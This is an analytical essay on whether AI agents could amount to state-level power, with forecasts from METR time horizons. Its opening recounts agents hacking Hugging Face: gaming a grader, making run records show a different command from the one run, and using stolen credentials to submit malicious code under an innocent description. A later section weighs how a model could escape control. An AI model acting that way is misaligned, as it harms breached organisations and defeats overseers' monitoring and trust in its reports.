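Hundreds of agents also spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not put in place. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text that proves an exercise complete, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the grader would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. By 13 July they still had no general method for defeating this supposed check.

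This is an example of correlated error. A thousand agents gave no more protection against the mistake than a few would have, because they had learned from the same paper and were reading one another's messages. People might have made the same mistake, since the agents' instructions also said that other approaches would fail. But a well-run team would probably have told one member to submit the answer and see what happened, and the agents' recruiters had found volunteers for riskier experiments.

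The investigation ran into a similar problem. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. They missed data, invented differences between datasets, and often accepted the attacking agents' account of events. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may have made the attacking agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

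### What a state agency has besides staff

The attackers on Hugging Face were not very secretive. They wrote tens of thousands of messages where any other agent could read them, and when they tried to hide something, it was mostly from an automated grader. At least 96 agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, but the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. Hugging Face had cut off the attackers' access by 13 July. By comparison, the SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for about nine months after releasing their code.

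OpenAI was slower to notice, and did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to help validate the report's findings. The agents went unnoticed by OpenAI for a while, probably more because nobody was looking than because they hid well.

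An intelligence agency also needs to keep its sources, access and knowledge of a target for decades as staff retire. The message board allowed some of this continuity on a small scale. The agent that started it left a research file for the agent that later became coordinator. But the group depended on agents whose runs lasted days at most. When many runs ended at the start of 12 July, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. An AI system could keep its files for as long as someone paid for storage, but neither case tested whether agents could still make good use of them after several years and several changes of model.

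Governments change their priorities, and their agencies have to follow. A spy service may spend years watching a country's army and then learn that its government now cares more about that country's banks. It then has to decide which operations to abandon and which sources to keep for later. The Hugging Face agents changed their methods several times, but their aim was always to pass the test. The aim was even more settled for the agents that ported Bun, because they were working from a finished program.

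Somebody must also answer for what an agency does. Officials can refuse an operation, stop it or lose their jobs over it, and a minister may have to explain it to a parliament or a foreign government. Among the Hugging Face agents, a coordinator's assignment had authority only if other agents were willing to accept it. One of the AI analysts partly excused the malicious code because the board had approved it, although the board was only the other agents taking part. An engineer was responsible for the Bun port, but if agents and tests did most of the checking, that engineer was answering for hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no human had read.

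## Why capability may not become power

A company or government that owned millions of expert AI workers would become powerful only if it also put them to use quickly, kept control of them, and acted before rivals adapted. The whole-state argument tends to assume that all three conditions will be met. Critics have good reasons to doubt this, though a delay that holds back a bank may not hold back a criminal gang or an army.

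### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a job shortens the whole job only as far as the other parts allow. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If design takes up 60% of a missile programme and AI does the design 100 times faster, the factor is:

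1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.5

A ten-year programme would take about four years, with three weeks for design and the rest for tests, factories and approvals.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI does its share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 60% of the work, it hardly matters whether it does that share 10 or 100 times faster, because the remaining 40% takes up nearly all the time. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War holds only if military technology advances about ten times as fast as usual. Even if AI works 100 times as fast as people, it would have to speed up about 91% of the work to achieve that. If testing and manufacture take a fifth of the time and AI can't shorten them, the programme can't go more than five times faster.

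Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a project if the steps stay the same, but AI might let engineers skip some of them, for example by simulating a test that they now carry out on a firing range. The law also covers only how long one project takes. A ministry that could run fifty projects at once might get far more weapons even if each one took as long as before.

Amodei accepted much of this in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that could hold back even a country of geniuses:

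- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a cleverer biologist, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much further ahead than people can now.
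- Laws, habits and governments get in the way, as when a new drug has to go through clinical trials.
- Physical laws limit how fast anything can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. It might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help build a bigger accelerator. He cites CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general, so a lack of insight seems to have caused much of the delay.

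One reader, in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks even this is too cautious, and doubts anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be worked around. But nobody can be confident that workarounds exist either. Timing also matters a great deal in a contest between states, because a workaround that takes ten years to develop won't help a government whose lead will last for two.

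### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They think AI may transform society, but over decades and mostly through existing institutions.

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals may start using the product quickly, but organisations have to change how they work before they get the full benefit. Narayanan also sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built with it are useful.

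His analogy is the electrification of factories. In the late nineteenth century, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that more capable AI automatically has more power. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this the heart of their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation largely determine how much power a system gets, so safety depends more on these than on the model. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that speculative writing on artificial general intelligence treats AI as a magic solvent for human institutions.

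Several critics expect much faster adoption. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. dkalish thinks the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will overcome many of the obstacles. Amodei accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI but says this will "merely buy us time". He expects start-ups to either help slow-moving large companies adopt it or take their customers.

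Amodei also argues that the share of work AI leaves unchanged, which limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's law, could steadily shrink. When earlier machines could do most of a job, people kept the part the machines couldn't do. AI developers look for the gaps in what a model can do and train the next one to fill them, often within months. This is a good reply for paperwork and programming, but training can't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete in a new factory.

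A single impressive model can't settle this dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who adopted their view after being disappointed by GPT-5 might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, Mythos doesn't refute that view. A better test is what organisations achieve once they have good models.

### What businesses got from AI in 2026

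Software should be an easy case for rapid gains, because AI is good at programming and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no matching increase.

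A bottleneck is one plausible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, Amdahl's law would fit those figures if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

This is only a rough illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and coding activity is not the same as coding speed. Programmers might also have written more code than they needed, or put more into each release. The flat downloads suggest that users' limited time and interest are another bottleneck.

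Large companies show a similar gap between using AI and profiting from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies that were already benefiting could have made larger gains without changing that share. Competition might also have led companies to pass some of the gains to customers as lower prices.

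The journalist Derek Thompson, a prominent critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action, but he accepts the economic part of their argument so far. He notes that American growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. Jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation have gained workers and pay. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss his argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

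The data so far are evidence against the prediction that capable models would transform the economy within a year or so. It is too early to tell whether the delay will last decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or a few years, as Amodei expects, because the data would look much the same in 2026 either way.

### Attackers and governments move at different speeds

A company that wants to use an AI agent may have to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and connect the agent to old computer systems. An attacker can skip nearly all of these steps, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption by businesses therefore does little to support their argument about misuse, which depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

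Attackers can also tolerate much less reliable AI, because they lose little from a failed attempt unless it alerts the target. A bank would quickly abandon an agent that failed with four customers out of five. GTG-1002 used a model that sometimes invented its results and got into only a handful of about 30 targets, but it still gained access to valuable organisations.

Attackers face bottlenecks after they break in. Somebody has to find a buyer for stolen data or launder a ransom payment. In the cases Anthropic described, people still decided how to make money from what they had stolen. Slow adoption of AI by businesses is a bad guide to how fast break-ins will spread, but may be a better guide to how long attackers will take to benefit from them.

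Governments are harder to predict. In peacetime, their purchasing rules and security checks can make them slower than businesses, and RAND's call for Washington to build a "conversion machine" implies that it doesn't have one yet. But a frightened government can suspend its own rules, pay for several approaches at once and order people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, built an atomic bomb in about three years.

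The Manhattan Project was an extreme case of a physical bottleneck. About 90% of its cost went on building factories and producing nuclear material, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons. AI scientists could have helped to design the factories, but workers would still have had to build and run them. A determined government can remove many of the human constraints on Amodei's list much faster than a company can, but it has much less of an advantage in removing the physical ones.

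### AI without a body

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the best counterargument to his takeover claim is that the AI would have no body. He replies that it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could also speed up robotics research or build its own fleet of robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met, and the AI could pay or manipulate people to work for it.

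The reply about paying people is convincing for single acts. In 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, after the Russian mercenary group Wagner recruited their ringleader online. An AI could plausibly recruit people the same way. But the police soon caught several of the men, and hiring an arsonist is far easier than keeping an army loyal when its soldiers start to die.

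Robots could do some of that work without needing to be loyal, but a fleet big enough to replace soldiers would need mines, factories and transport. An AI that tried to build one would face the same delays as any other arms manufacturer, and would also have to get the materials without a government questioning their purpose. Hijacking existing robots would be quicker, but robots such as self-driving taxis would be of limited use for holding a city.

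An AI's lack of a body matters much less if the AI works for a government, because that government already has soldiers, police and factories. It is a much bigger problem for a company that wants to rule a country or for an AI system acting on its own.

### Who can switch it off

An AI workforce needs chips, electricity, cooling and a government that allows it to operate. A rival state might try to sabotage its data centres, as in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) scenario, but the host government can simply order the developer to stop running it.

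According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

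Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company said that a demonstration of the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the technique had exposed unrestricted hacking abilities, including the ability to find unknown flaws. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

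Anthropic obeyed anyway and, despite Mythos's hacking skill, lost the use of its best products within hours of receiving the first letter. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos without a licence, and that international access to Fable returned on 1 July, after a 19-day wait, with tighter safeguards.

Governments had previously applied export controls to chips and model weights, but this was the first time anyone had enforced them against access to a running model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

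Developers have also paused parts of their own work. The table lists these pauses alongside the government's order. Its sources are OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and news reports from Axios, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice everyone's | 14 days for some Mythos partners, 19 days for Fable abroad |
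| August | OpenAI | Trial-and-error training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training exercises, as well as hacking tests run by outsiders | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
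| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |

Companies can evidently interrupt their most valuable work when they think it is dangerous, even with rivals close behind. But most of these pauses were short and covered only part of the company's work. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the September pause did not delay a newer OpenAI model for long. The ability to shut systems down is also of little use until someone notices a problem, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

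Switching AI off will probably become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. The shutdown in June interrupted businesses that had built Fable or Mythos into their daily work. A government that ran its tax system or air defences on one company's models would hesitate much longer before sending a letter to shut them off.

The whole-state claim depends heavily on who owns the models. A company whose models run in American data centres can't use them to rival the American state for long unless that state tolerates it. If the US government controls the models, no higher authority can order it to stop. Most other countries would rely on AI that a foreign government could take away. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading systems. They also report the French president's warning that European governments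 could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

### AI that leaves the data centre

A government can't recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment by AISI and its American counterpart in which Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. It also never ran code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. A government could therefore still withdraw the strongest models fairly easily, but not a weaker one that can sometimes take over an undefended network.

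Some people fear that a closed model might escape too. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, told CBS News that humans could not "unplug" the most advanced models because they would copy themselves to thousands of other computers. It also reports the reply of Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who said there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models running in the wild because they need what are effectively supercomputers.

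Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of the hardware involved, since Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Stored in a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each parameter, its weights alone would take up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

That is more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, but it would just about fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. As Tait says, a model of this size couldn't run usefully on an ordinary home computer, but it could run on a couple of rented or stolen servers in somebody else's data centre, and there are many of those. "Zero chance" is therefore too strong, though an escaped model would also have to copy a huge file out of its developer's network, pay for the servers and avoid being noticed by their owners. A developer could make each of these steps harder with ordinary monitoring.

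Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack. They object to saying that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They think much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that people can keep advanced AI under control mainly through such external restraints. The AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing that control won't be enough without alignment, meaning AI whose own goals are the ones its makers intended.

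Losing control of an AI system would reduce its owner's power without necessarily making anyone safer. If a general's drones began following their own plans, the general could no longer direct them, but they would still be armed. Someone assessing a claim about AI and power should therefore ask whose power it concerns.

### Defenders get the same tools

The companies that build the best hacking AI have tried to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software, and OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient, because open models follow the best closed ones within months. On The Last Ones, open models trailed by about seven months, which is roughly how long a head start early access can provide.

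Older AI systems had already helped defenders in some cases. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Google's Big Sleep agent, which in 2025 found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used SQLite database. SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. The same year, systems in a DARPA competition found and repaired flaws in real open-source software without human help. A 2024 IBM study found that organisations that used a lot of security AI lost on average over $2 million less per breach, although they may also have better security staff.

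Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, as a reassuring precedent. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and anyone can download them. They still became mainly a defensive tool, partly because a software maker can test its own code more thoroughly than an outsider can. But the comparison covers only part of what attackers gain from an AI agent, which, unlike a fuzzer, can also turn a flaw into an attack and then move through the victim's network.

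The earlier transition wasn't painless either. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. This time, they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of their systems.

Finding flaws is also often the quickest part of fixing them. A software maker has to write a repair and test it, and then every user has to install it. If finding a flaw takes up 30% of the time until everyone is safe, Amdahl's law gives the benefit of finding flaws 100 times faster:

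1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.4

The whole process would be only 1.4 times faster. Attackers can use AI to target anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Many hospitals can't simply install a fix and restart a computer, because a scanner or a ward may depend on that computer.

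Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that governments have prepared for the wrong kind of shock. After Edward Snowden disclosed American spying in 2013, agencies restricted access to their secrets and had about a decade to absorb the damage. Blank thinks this worked because leaks like Snowden's were one-off events. Mythos changes what people can do, and developers now release a stronger model every few months, so defenders may have to adjust continuously.

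Early access also widens the gap between organisations. A large bank can hire people to run the best models and act on what they find, but a small hospital may have neither the staff nor computers new enough to update. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to countries. When the US government suspended Fable and Mythos in June, it took them away from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers.

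### Whether ordinary controls will be enough

Security experts disagree about how much all this favours attackers. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines, keep access to them or escape the police.

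Other specialists agreed with Martin that people could prevent the worst outcomes. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Johnson that recent incidents deserved to be taken seriously, but that it was "magical thinking" to go from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything and killing everyone. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said companies could monitor their agents, limit what they are allowed to do and watch for unusual behaviour. He acknowledged that this would mean giving up some capability and speed. For that reason, a system's best test score may overstate what a careful owner can get from it.

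The Mirai botnet of 2016 offers some support to both sides. Three young Americans wrote software that took over cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying default passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them. After one of the three published the code, other attackers used it to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. So a small group with modest skills could already cause serious disruption without AI. But the three never came close to controlling the internet, and all of them pleaded guilty the following year.

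AI agents could find new ways into devices when the old ones closed, which Mirai could not do, but they would also leave traces. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Only organisations that monitor for attacks benefit from this, and models have improved a lot since then.

Martin and Hartman could be right about well-run networks even if attacks on everyone else become much more common. The most informative evidence would be a record of which organisations attackers breach. If nearly all the new victims have unpatched machines or nobody watching for intruders, ordinary controls probably work and too few organisations use them. If attackers start to get into many well-patched, closely watched networks and stay there, Amodei's warning will deserve much more weight than it does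 now, given the details it leaves out.

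## Estimating when the level might be reached

The usual way to estimate when AI will reach a given level is to extend the trend in time horizons. The assessor picks a length of task to stand for the level, then works out how many times the current horizon would have to double to get there:

date = date of current measurement + doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the target is 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work for one skilled person, and the best model's horizon is 16 hours. Getting from 16 to 1,000 hours takes log₂(62.5), or about six doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, six doublings take two years.

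### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, which pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

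A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any particular task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent with a 1,000-hour horizon might never manage some kinds of operation, however often its owner tried.

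### The inputs and the dates they give

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. METR could not give a more exact figure because its tasks did not allow reliable measurements above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

METR has since added longer tasks and published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The calculations below treat a working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reached in September 2026, when OpenAI released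 Astra.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period they cover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. A longer period includes years when models improved more slowly, while a shorter one relies on fewer models.

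| Starting point | Doubling time | 1,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | August 2027 | July 2029 |
| | 4 months | March 2028 | September 2030 |
| | 7 months | September 2029 | February 2034 |
| Astra, 40 hours, September 2026 | 89 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |
| | 3.6 months | January 2028 | May 2030 |
| | 7 months | May 2029 | November 2033 |

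The two starting points give similar dates. The horizon grew from 16 to 40 hours, or 1.3 doublings, in the about six months between Mythos Preview's evaluation and Astra's release, so it doubled roughly every four and a half months. Growth may have been slower, because Mythos Preview's true horizon could have been well above 16 hours.

Critics often object to the 50% standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that it reveals little about reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. But requiring 80% success delays the date by only about nine months, compared with a 50% horizon that doubles every four months. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is four hours, so reaching 1,000 hours would take eight doublings. At 4.2 months each, AISI's estimate for the 80% horizon, a model would get there around the end of 2028.

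Even an 80% success rate may be far too low for steps whose failure could expose a whole hacking operation. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Whether a team's hours add up

The 200,000 hours in the table correspond to the 100 person-years of work in an operation at OC4, RAND's level for leading state-sponsored groups. With this target, the faster rates give a date of 2030 instead of around 2028, and a rate of seven months per doubling gives late 2033 or early 2034.

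But METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up. By its definition, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A 200,000-hour task would be a single piece of work that kept one person busy for a century, and no hacking operation contains one. Much of a state's hacking work can easily be split among many people.

A better target is the longest part of the operation that one person has to follow from start to finish. If an OC4 operation needs a leader who follows it for a full year, that part takes about 2,000 hours, only one doubling more than 1,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's level, AI would reach 2,000 hours in May 2028.

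That date assumes that other copies could do the remaining 198,000 hours of work and coordinate well enough to be useful, which time horizons don't measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for a few days, which is some evidence that agents can work together, but a year-long operation would need much more coordination. The 200,000-hour target is therefore probably too demanding as a test of one agent's skill, while the 2,000-hour target leaves out much of what makes a team effective.

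### The HACCA dates

Ee and colleagues used the same method to estimate that HACCAs, agents able to run whole hacking campaigns alone, may be feasible by about 2028 to 2030. Their target was a horizon of one month, which they counted as about 192 hours. Starting from GPT-5.2's software horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, with a doubling time of seven months, they arrived at late 2028. Starting from the 80-minute hacking horizon that AISI measured in about mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months, they arrived at spring 2030.

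They called this a naive extrapolation, and newer measurements have changed its inputs. Starting from Astra's 40 hours, reaching the software calculation's 192 hours would take only 2.3 more doublings. That would happen in May 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around the end of 2027 if each takes seven.

The target date for hacking also moves a year earlier, to spring 2029. AISI's earlier trend implied a horizon of about three hours by spring 2026, but Mythos Preview solved every AISI task rated at eight hours or more. The new date assumes a horizon of eight hours in April 2026 and keeps the old doubling time of eight months. This correction is rough because the tasks' time ratings are uncertain.

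These new dates don't show that a HACCA will exist in 2027, because Ee and colleagues assumed that current progress would continue and that the tests represent the work a HACCA must do. They noted that the tests leave out long-term secrecy, coordination among many agents and adaptation to an opponent. If a HACCA needs all of these abilities, it can't exist until the last of them is developed. They also acknowledged that a one-month horizon might be too short a target. Requiring a six-month horizon would have moved their range to between spring 2030 and early 2032.

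Operating a computer through its screen could be one of the slower skills to develop. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, though they were growing at a similar rate. If the gap is still that large, computer use lags software by about two years if horizons double every four months, or three to four years if they double every seven. Ee and colleagues expect reconnaissance, the stage when hackers study a target, to depend heavily on computer use. But a hacking agent can do much of its work through a command line, so the delay to hacking may be shorter than the lag in computer use.

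### How far the trend can be trusted

METR has few long tasks, so its measurements of the best models are imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, enough to move a predicted date by 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

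The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at a four-month doubling time. He could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

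Some tenfold increases in time horizon may also be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was fairly regular, which is some support for extending the trend. But nobody knows whether it stays regular between 40 and 1,000 hours.

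METR also has to decide how to score cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check and rescore if necessary. There are so few long tasks that the reviewers' decisions about a handful of runs could change a model's horizon considerably.

The tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer. The people METR times are new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises that the tasks in METR's original paper involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and that few of them punish mistakes. Both differences matter a great deal for hacking against live defenders.

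### Time horizons on real work

AI companies have begun to report how well agents do on the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the working week that METR measured for Astra.

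Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into time horizons are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Some of the gap comes from measuring task length differently. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so the same task is longer on METR's scale than on the company's.

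If real work stayed 33 times behind, the delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's own figures show faster growth at lower success rates. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October on 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Both findings could be right if agents are getting much better at hard tasks while still failing on many easy ones. The faster growth is more relevant to a hacker who can retry, and the slower growth is more relevant to a state that needs a particular operation to work the first time.

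### If AI speeds up AI research

A fixed doubling time also assumes that AI research keeps lengthening the horizon at the same rate. Each doubling could take less time than the last if AI does more of the research, or more time if chips, data or ideas run short. The table starts with Astra's 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | 1,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
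|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| The same time | January 2028 | May 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | May 2028 | May 2033 |

The choice changes the estimated date by only six months for a 1,000-hour target, but by four and a half years for a 200,000-hour target. The estimate for such a distant target therefore depends mostly on whether one assumes progress will speed up.

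The main evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

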